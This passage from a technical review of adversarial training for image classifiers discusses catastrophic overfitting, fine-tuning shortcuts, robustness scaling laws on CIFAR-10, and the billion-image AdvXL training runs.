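With the recommended step of $1.25\epsilon$, this length is $0.89\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. At a budget of eight levels, that equals the length of a plain FGSM perturbation of about seven levels, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a step of seven levels should work just as well without a random start. It did, reaching 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for FGSM at the full eight levels, all with early stopping.

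With the random start, robust accuracy still collapses, but at a larger perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the largest workable budget rose from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. Free training also collapses at larger budgets.

Wong and colleagues' ImageNet runs avoided the collapse because the usual budget there, 4/255, is small enough. At larger budgets, the same collapse appears to happen on ImageNet too. With $m = 2$, Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 8.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 6/255 and 0.02% at 7/255, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They published this result before the phenomenon had a name.

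### Remedies for the collapse

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training in time. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images, and stop if accuracy on it suddenly drops. On CIFAR-10 this saved the run that started from clean images, which ended with 38.9% robust accuracy, and the run with the 16/255 step, which ended with 40.4%. Because training ends early, clean accuracy is around 71% instead of 85%.

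GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, addresses the cause. It adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This keeps the loss close to linear, so that one step continues to find damaging perturbations. In their main comparison, on CIFAR-10, it was the only fast method that didn't collapse at large budgets, and it came close to PGD-10. Without it, the gap at 16/255 was wide: random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.2%, and PGD-10 reached 30.7%. But the penalty contains gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate through a gradient computation, and this takes back some of the time that the one-step attack saved.

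Later remedies are based on other explanations of the failure. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which the attack generates but which don't fool the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, until the network loses its robustness. One of Lin's methods penalises these examples. Another perturbs the network's weights during training to break up what Lin calls pseudo-robust shortcuts, ways of classifying one-step examples correctly without being robust. The largest dataset used to test the penalty was ImageNet-100, which has only a tenth of ImageNet's classes, and the largest for the weight perturbation was Tiny-ImageNet.

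Early stopping would transfer easily to full ImageNet, since it only requires an occasional PGD attack on one batch. The main evidence for GradAlign and Lin's methods comes from smaller datasets. Such methods are also less needed on ImageNet as long as the perturbation budget stays at 4/255.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial training also takes less compute if it starts from a network already trained on clean images and is limited to a short final phase. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, do this for ten epochs with PGD. The learning rate rises in equal steps from 0.0001 to 0.0005 over the first five epochs, to preserve what the network learned from clean images, then halves every epoch. They chose the fast decay because PGD training overfits. The longer they held the learning rate constant, the better a ResNet-18 did on attacked training images and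 the worse it did on attacked test images.

They report that fine-tuning cuts training time by a factor of 8 to 10, and they tested it on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 2/255, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took 32 hours and gave 69.5% clean and 43.0% robust accuracy. PGD training from scratch took about 280 hours and gave 68.0% and 45.0%. Fine-tuning was thus 2 points lower on robust accuracy and 1.5 points higher on clean accuracy, a better trade-off on clean images than free or fast training offers.

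The tenfold saving leaves out the time for ordinary training on clean images. On CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues list 486 minutes for fine-tuning a wide ResNet and about 750 for training the same network on clean images, so the 486 can't include the ordinary training. Together the two steps take about 1,240 minutes, compared with about 5,000 for PGD training, which reduces the saving to about fourfold. This matters less for ImageNet, because ordinary ResNet-50 weights are free to download. For a new dataset with a billion images, someone would have to do the ordinary training first.

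Better pretraining also improved the result. Jeddi and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained with semi-supervised learning on a billion-scale image collection and adversarially fine-tuned it on ImageNet alone. In the same 32 hours, it reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 50.5% robust accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 7.5 points higher than the standard ResNet-50's.

Gupta and colleagues reached a different conclusion about when to introduce adversarial examples. Their method, delayed adversarial training, uses clean images until the training loss levels off and then switches to PGD-10, because the finished network treats adversarial examples generated early in training much like clean images. They report up to 2.5 times less training time on CIFAR, with equal or better accuracy. In their WideResNet runs on CIFAR-10, the learning rate first fell after epoch 100 of 155. Switching at that point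 would take about as much compute as three ordinary runs, compared with 6.7 for using PGD-10 throughout.

But Gupta and colleagues warn against switching any later. Networks switched after a cut in the learning rate did worse on both clean and attacked images, and they concluded that starting from a fully converged ordinary network isn't feasible. Jeddi and colleagues, however, start from such a network successfully. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In Gupta and colleagues' schedule, the rate has already fallen by the time of a late switch and keeps falling, whereas Jeddi and colleagues begin a new schedule in which it rises again. The ImageNet results support fine-tuning, as do the strong ImageNet networks of Singh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, which also started from ordinary pre-training.

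### Attacking only selected examples

Fine-tuning skips the attack for whole epochs. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) skip it for most of the images in every batch. Their idea is that an image the network classifies with great confidence teaches it little when attacked. For each image they compute the margin, the score $z_y$ of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

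$$\text{margin}(x) = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

They then draw a quarter of the batch at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to margin size, and run PGD-10 on those images. The loss combines the attacked quarter with the whole batch of clean images. For the first two epochs they ignore the margins and select purely at random, because an untrained network's margins are not very informative. A second version is more likely to select images whose weight gradients point in the same direction as the batch average.

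On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at 8/255 and under a 40-step attack, they report:

| Images attacked in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| Random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |

Attacking only examples chosen by margin seems to work better than attacking all of them, but the baseline is weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.5% from a ResNet-18 with PGD-10 at the same perturbation budget. The 11.6% in the first row is also odd, because ordinarily trained networks usually get about 0% at this budget. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack as one of their tests but give no results for it.

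The measured saving is also much smaller than the paper's claim of "nearly a 2×" reduction. Training time fell from 255.6 minutes to 198.5, a factor of 1.3. Attacking fewer images still takes ten sequential steps, and a GPU doesn't necessarily process a quarter of a batch in a quarter of the time.

Ye and colleagues tested their selective method only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. There is reason to doubt that it would carry over to ImageNet, because it trains on a mix of clean and attacked images, which sharply lowered robust accuracy in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments. Xie and Yuille used a much larger budget, but the selective method uses an even higher share of clean images.

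### How the savings compare

Training with attacks that take less compute loses more robustness as the perturbation budget grows. On ImageNet at 2/255, free and fast training are about 1.5 points below the PGD result that Jeddi and colleagues list. At 4/255, free training is 4.5 points below PGD-2, and on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, one-step training is more than eight points below PGD-10. One would expect this if curvature is the cause, since a larger budget takes the attack further from the image.

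In the table, brackets show the baseline for each saving. An asterisk marks a robust accuracy measured on a different dataset, which can't be compared with the other rows. The fine-tuning row can be compared only roughly, even with fast training at 2/255, because Jeddi and colleagues don't report how many attack steps they used in their ImageNet test or what hardware they used for their timings. None of the robust accuracies comes from AutoAttack, so they are likely to look better than RobustBench results at the same perturbation budget.

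| Method | What it lowers | Saving in time | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4 | Multiplier | 3.5× over PGD-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 31.8% (36.3%) |
| Fast | Multiplier compared with PGD; epochs compared with free | 4.3× over free, or 3.2× at equal precision | ImageNet, 2/255 | 43.4% (43.3%) |
| Fast | As above | As above | ImageNet, 4/255 | 30.2% (31.1%) |
| Fine-tuning | Images attacked | About 9× over PGD, without the ordinary training | ImageNet, 2/255 | 43.0% (45.0%) |
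| Delayed attacks | Images attacked | Up to 2.5× over PGD-10 | CIFAR, 8/255 | Similar to full training* |
| Selective, by margin | Images attacked | 1.3× over PGD-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.3% (38.0%)* |

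## What do scaling laws say about buying robustness with data and compute?

Attacks that need less compute make a given level of robustness possible with less training compute. To raise that level, researchers have mostly used more training images, larger networks and more compute. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from these quantities. The main laws for adversarial training come from CIFAR-10, because hundreds of runs on ImageNet would take too much compute. The argument for more data predates these laws and began with a proof.

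### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that in a simple model of data, learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one. Each example is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The numbers follow

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

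so the two classes are round clouds of points centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. A typical entry of $\theta^*$ has size 1, while the noise $\sigma$ in each entry can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. No single entry reveals the class, but all $d$ of them together do.

For ordinary classification, one labeled example $(x, y)$ is enough. With high probability, a learner that sets its weights to $w = yx$ and classifies each new point $x'$ by the sign of $w^\top x'$ misclassifies at most 1% of new points.

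For robustness, the learner has to average $n$ examples to get cleaner weights. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can shift the sum $w^\top x$ by $\epsilon$ times the total absolute size of the weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. After averaging, each weight still contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. While this noise dominates, the attacker can shift the sum by roughly $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The true signal contributes about $d$, so the classifier survives only if

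$$d > \frac{\epsilon\, d\, \sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad n > \epsilon^2 \sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

This rough argument gives the right order of magnitude. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets up to 1/4. They also prove that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm gets nearly half of the attacked points wrong, however much computing power it has. The proof needs only one perturbation per class, a shift after which the two clouds coincide as far as anyone can infer from the examples.

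The dimension $d$ is the number of values in an image. Its square root is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, so ImageNet would require seven times as many examples at the same perturbation budget. The usual ImageNet budget is half as large, which divides the requirement by four, to 1.75 times that of CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but only about 1,280 per class instead of 5,000. This calculation illustrates the formula but doesn't forecast real requirements, since photographs don't form two round clouds.

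For some data distributions, the gap between the number of examples needed for standard and robust learning can disappear. In a second model, each class has a template vector of +1s and −1s, and its examples are copies with some entries flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and can then learn robustly from a single example. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues needed far fewer images for robustness on MNIST when they added a fixed thresholding layer. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

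Their CIFAR-10 results do seem to reflect a shortage of data. A wide ResNet classified nearly all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

More data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for both of the models above in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, at least until the dataset reaches a certain size. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can also help or hurt a robust model's own clean accuracy, or do one and then the other. On CIFAR-10, however, the networks trained with the most extra data have so far been more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

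### Extra images without labels

The extra images may not need labels, which are expensive. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into two parts. One part measures ordinary accuracy, and the other measures stability, meaning whether the prediction stays the same under attack. A learner can measure and improve stability without labels. The TRADES loss has the same two parts.

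Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that unlabelled examples can fill the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model. The number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is also enough for robustness, up to a constant, provided that the learner has enough unlabelled examples. Their practical method, robust self-training, has three steps:

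1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Run adversarial training with the TRADES loss on both sets.

For CIFAR-10, "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" used 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Most of that collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers trained a classifier to select 50,000 likely images per class, and they excluded any that closely resembled a test image. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the resulting network reached 62.5% robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra data improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

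Extra images improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

The returns from adding data diminish. Carmon and colleagues got about half of their robustness gain on CIFAR-10 from the first 100,000 unlabelled images and the rest from the next 400,000. Counting the 50,000 labelled images, the dataset first tripled and then grew by a factor of 3.7, and robustness rose by about 3.5 points each time. This fits robustness growing with the logarithm of dataset size, but three dataset sizes are too few to establish a law, and Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make the trend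 hard to judge.

In the Gaussian model, irrelevant examples also increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only a share $a$ of the examples belongs to the task, the learner needs $1/a$ times as many relevant examples, and therefore $1/a^2$ times as many examples in total. Real networks still became noticeably more robust when half of the added images were random.

### Synthetic images

After Carmon and colleagues' work, researchers turned to generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which can produce any number of new images in its style. Bartoldson and colleagues report that earlier researchers had used synthetic datasets of up to 50 million images, and that the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack before their own work was 71.07%. Mądry and colleagues' original network reaches about 44% on the same measure. Architectures, loss functions and training schedules also improved over those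 years, so only part of the 27-point rise comes from data.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained one network on 300 million synthetic images and no real ones. It reached 71.7%, higher than any earlier network that had used real images. The image generators were themselves trained on the real CIFAR-10 training set, so the result doesn't show that robust training can do without real images.

### The return on compute

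Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to know how much longer computing power alone could drive progress. Their 320 CIFAR-10 models varied in size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps (from 1 to 10), length of training, and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. The training runs spanned a factor of about a hundred in compute. They divided that range into 19 bins, took the model with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

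$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}$$

with $C = 50.86$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. ($C$ depends on the unit of compute, but $\alpha$ doesn't.) Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023. A model at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same step multiplies the electricity bill by about 8.9.

An exponent this small makes long extrapolations almost meaningless. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute if $\alpha$ is exactly 0.01, but that figure is rounded. The answer falls to about 30,000 times at 0.015 and rises to over 20 trillion at 0.005. The fit is also loose ($R^2$ = 0.76), and Debenedetti and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The safe conclusion is that, within the range they tested, a tenfold increase in compute added roughly one or two points.

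Their failure to reproduce an earlier result is another reason for caution. They wrote their training program from scratch and followed a published recipe with a large WideResNet, a million synthetic images and 400 epochs. The original paper reported 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they got 59.92%, despite checking the code and settings carefully. On their curve, gaining 3.7 points takes nearly 400 times the compute, so some unidentified detail of the training setup mattered more than the entire range of compute in the study. They take this as a sign that the leading methods are brittle, but it may equally mean that their program was missing something. In that case, the curve describes a weaker recipe than the best available one.

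### A law that includes data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects of network size, dataset size and image quality. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and showed each image to the network only once where possible. To vary image quality, they used three generators and stopped one of them after different numbers of steps. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. The FID of their datasets ranged from 1.65 to 35.5.

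The main formula predicts the loss under attack (here the TRADES loss, which also counts clean images):

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of samples seen. The first term is the loss from having a finite network, the second is the loss from having finite data, and $E'$ is what would remain if both were infinite. Quality enters through the last two:

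$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The other fitted values are $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. Worse images raise the floor $E'$ and lower $B'$, so adding more of them helps less. The formula predicted the losses on two synthetic datasets that were not used in the fit.

To turn loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

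$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Their best network can serve as a worked example. It had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples with an FID of roughly 1.65. The size term comes to 0.059, the data term to 0.075 and the floor to 0.561, for a total of 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. (The match is a little lucky, because the line predicts accuracy under a PGD attack that usually gives results about a point higher.)

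Most of that loss would remain even with an infinite network and infinite data of the same quality, which would raise accuracy by only ten points, to about 84%. Perfect synthetic images would raise that limit by another six points, to about 90%.

The formula also implies how best to divide a compute budget between network size and data. Since total compute is about $7822\,ND$ for these networks, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, both should grow at nearly the same rate. With poor-quality images, network size should grow faster than data. At an FID of 35.5, a plain power-law fit had the best network size growing as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27.

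According to the scaling laws, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute on a network with 79 million parameters and more data, and got 71.59%, about a point better than the larger network's 70.69%. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training compute to do as well. This is often worthwhile, because a smaller network takes less compute each time someone uses it.

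### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues claim that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with perfect synthetic data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. That is around a billion times the compute of their best network. By their formula, the best use of $10^{30}$ FLOPs would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion 32-by-32-pixel images.

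How far should one trust the 90%? It depends on the form of the law. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three, and their loss estimates convert to these accuracies:

| Form of the law | Ceiling with perfect data | Accuracy at 10²⁵ FLOPs, FID 1.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law in compute | none | 88% |
| The formula above | 90% | 80% |
| A variant in which poor images limit the benefit of more data | 87% | 79% |

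The plain power law has no floor, so it can't produce a plateau short of perfect accuracy. All three curves fit the existing runs reasonably well, but their predictions differ by up to nine points at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, thousands of times the compute of the largest run. Converting loss to accuracy also requires extrapolation. The runs are much stronger evidence for a slowdown than for a particular ceiling.

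The attacked images provide the other evidence for a ceiling. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed these to GPT-4 and to three people, all members of their research team. Each chose a class and gave a confidence level. An image counted as still fitting its label if at least two of the four chose the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, such as dog for an image that had originally shown a horse.

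If people also correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right under attack, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The finding that some attacked images deserve a different label is convincing, and anyone can check it in the published examples. The agreement between the two 90% figures is much weaker evidence. Three colleagues who know CIFAR-10 well are a small and unusual sample. They also misclassified some of the same 2,629 images before the attack, when their accuracy was in the high eighties, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack targeted the network rather than the people, and an attacker who could compute gradients through a person's visual system might reduce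 their accuracy much further, so 90.46% isn't a measure of human robustness in the same sense.

If a strong attack can make an image of a horse look like a dog within the perturbation budget, adversarial training may sometimes teach the network to call a dog a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step attack they used in training had produced an image that looked halfway between the two animals. They suggest removing such images from both training and the benchmark.

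### How different are the two studies?

Debenedetti and colleagues sound more pessimistic about scaling than Bartoldson and colleagues, who set a record and published a recipe for efficient training. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as scaling. Debenedetti and colleagues mixed good and bad ways of using compute, including more epochs on the same images, and had at most a million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues kept adding new images and worked out the best balance between data and network size.

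The two groups' estimates differ less than their tone suggests. For a network with 73.7% robust accuracy, Debenedetti and colleagues' law predicts that ten times the compute would add 1.7 percentage points. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of 2.4 points if network size and data grow equally, then 1.8 for the next tenfold increase. Both groups conclude that scale alone won't solve the problem and that better algorithms and data would help more.

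We can't tell from either study what happens on ImageNet. Both used one dataset with ten classes and tiny images, one family of networks, and one perturbation budget, 8/255. With a thousand classes and 49 times as many pixel values, the constants would certainly change, and the exponents might too. ImageNet's budget is half as large in each pixel value, so fewer attacked images may become invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work in which small $\ell_2$ perturbations of ImageNet pictures fooled people, but that work didn't measure how much of the standard ImageNet benchmark is affected. ImageNet also had much more room for improvement by means other than more data and compute. The 25-point rise on ImageNet between 2020 and 2023 came with new architectures and recipes, whose effects can't be predicted from a law fitted to WideResNets.

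Among more recent scaling studies, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examined neural search engines, which match queries to passages of text. Their robustness to attack followed a clean law as the models or datasets grew, but only after adversarial training. If the same holds for images, laws fitted to adversarially trained networks can't be used to predict the robustness of ordinary ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that attack success falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters across a varied set of image models, but its average covers random perturbations, masks and corrupted images, which are much weaker tests than AutoAttack.

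### Exponential misalignment

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) gives a geometric explanation that might seem to imply a harder limit. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like nothing to a person. To sample this set, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident.

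They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, one measure is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

which is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line, and equals the full number of dimensions if it is the same in every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the answer is about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of one class it is about 10. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet fills over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which is where the "exponential" comes from.

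The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, each dimension it lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from the images. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet. The sets of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had about 250 dimensions, 25 times as many as the photographs. For a few of these networks' classes, samples generated from noise were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

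One weakness of this measure is its 90% confidence threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often above 95%, so the threshold selects a much more extreme set of inputs for a robust network. Multiplying a network's scores by a constant would change this set without changing any of the network's decisions, so the measure can vary while robustness stays the same. An attacker also only needs to make the network choose a wrong class, at any confidence.

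Even if low dimension is a precondition for robustness, as Salvatore and colleagues argue, this doesn't establish a limit to scaling, because they don't fit a law for how dimension changes with data or compute. The networks in their comparison became lower-dimensional through existing training methods that weren't designed for that purpose. Several of the most robust had trained on synthetic images, which Salvatore and colleagues suggest help by bringing the network's set closer to the real distribution. Even the best networks they measured remain far from natural images by this standard, and experiments would be needed to determine whether a thousand times more data would close the distance.

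## What happened when the training set grew to a billion images?

Scaling laws fitted on CIFAR-10 can't show whether adversarial training still helps on a web-scale dataset. In 2024, Zeyu Wang and three colleagues at UC Santa Cruz tested this directly with a method called AdvXL, described in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their largest network had a billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest adversarially trained network before it. They trained it on DataComp-1B, which has about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet-1K. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, it classified 71.0% of ImageNet test images correctly. The best earlier network in their comparison, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, had reached 59.6%.

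### Cheap pre-training and a short finish

Running three attack steps on billions of full-size images would have taken far too much compute. AdvXL therefore does nearly all of its training on small images with a weak attack, and uses the images and attack of a normal ImageNet run only at the end:

1. In pre-training, the network learns from images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and attacked with PGD-1. The single step is 4/255, the whole budget, so this is close to the attack in fast adversarial training.
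2. In fine-tuning, it learns from images of 224 by 224 pixels attacked with PGD-3, again with steps of 4/255.

Pre-training uses smaller images, which take a quarter of the arithmetic per pass, and PGD-1, which needs two forward and backward passes where fine-tuning with PGD-3 needs four. A pre-training sample therefore takes about an eighth as much compute as a fine-tuning sample.

The networks are plain vision transformers. In a name such as ViT-L/16, the letter gives the model size (B for base, L for large, H for huge, g for giant) and the number is the patch width in pixels.

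Pre-training for the two largest models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, used even smaller images, at 84 by 84 pixels, but two attack steps. It ran for 5.12 billion samples, about four passes through DataComp-1B. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K then took 30 epochs at 224 pixels and another 5 at 336. Fine-tuning made up less than 1% of the samples and about 9% of the compute.

### Captions in place of labels

DataComp-1B has captions instead of labels, so AdvXL uses a text encoder, the half of a CLIP model that handles text, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. That list serves as the correct answer for the image, and the network is trained to produce a matching list from the image.

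Let $u_i$ be the list for image $i$ and $v_i$ the list for its caption, both scaled to length 1. The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then largest when image $i$ and caption $j$ fit each other well. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right)$$

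The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The number $\tau$, which training also adjusts, sets how strongly small differences in fit affect these probabilities.

Each batch is in effect a classification task in which the captions are the classes. Given an image of a fox on a rock, the attack alters it to match its own caption less well and the others better. The network then learns to match the altered image to the fox caption.

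The text encoder stays frozen throughout, so only the image side needs attacks and weight updates. The text encoder's size made little difference. A ViT-L/16 trained on LAION-400M reached 62.2% robust accuracy with a base or large text encoder and 62.3% with a huge one. The text encoder came from CLIPA, a cheaper form of CLIP training that some of the same researchers had developed. AdvXL therefore benefits from an earlier, non-adversarial training run on web data, and its compute totals don't seem to include that run.

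### What the shortcuts cost

The AdvXL researchers tested each shortcut on ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-1K, with 200 epochs of pre-training. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20, which is a somewhat easier test than AutoAttack. Besides shrinking the images, they tried hiding parts of them, since a transformer can simply skip the hidden patches. All the networks in this table had the same full-resolution fine-tuning:

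| Images in pre-training | Pre-training compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, complete | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, random 75% hidden | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| 224 pixels, all but one block hidden | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels cuts compute by 75% and lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random saves the same amount of compute but lowers robust accuracy by 8 points, presumably because a small image of a whole object is more useful for training than scattered pieces of a large one.

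The 75% saving applies only to pre-training. Fine-tuning still runs at full size, and including it lowers the saving to about 60%. (The paper gives the length of fine-tuning for this run as both 20 and 30 epochs, but the saving is about the same either way.) In the billion-image runs, fine-tuning is such a small share of the total that including it barely changes the saving.

Those runs also used a harsher setting than the default, which may matter more. An 84-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches gives 36 tokens, the same number as a 96-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches. In the table, the 96-pixel setting lowers robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Earlier work on CLIPA found that larger networks lose less from shortened inputs, so the loss for ViT-H and ViT-g is probably smaller. But the ablations cover only ViT-B/16, so nobody knows how much robustness the largest networks lost.

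Weak attacks in pre-training turned out to be almost free. With one, two or three steps, robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%. Clean accuracy was actually best with one step, at 73.0%, compared with 71.8% with three. The number of steps mattered more in fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning after pre-training at 112 pixels | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 224 pixels, PGD-1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
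| 224 pixels, PGD-2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 224 pixels, PGD-3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Fine-tuning with PGD-3 on larger images added 13.2 points of robust accuracy. Most of this gain came from the image size, since fine-tuning with a single attack step already added 11.3 points and two more steps added only 1.9. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that spending the same extra compute on longer pre-training did much worse. So the network needs adversarial training at the image size at which it will be attacked, but a fairly short period of it is enough.

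### What happened as everything grew

These compute savings allowed the researchers to do a series of runs with larger networks, more data and longer training. Every network ended its training with 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels. "Samples" in the table counts pre-training only, and robust accuracy is again measured under PGD-20.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Samples | Compute | Clean | Robust |
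|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
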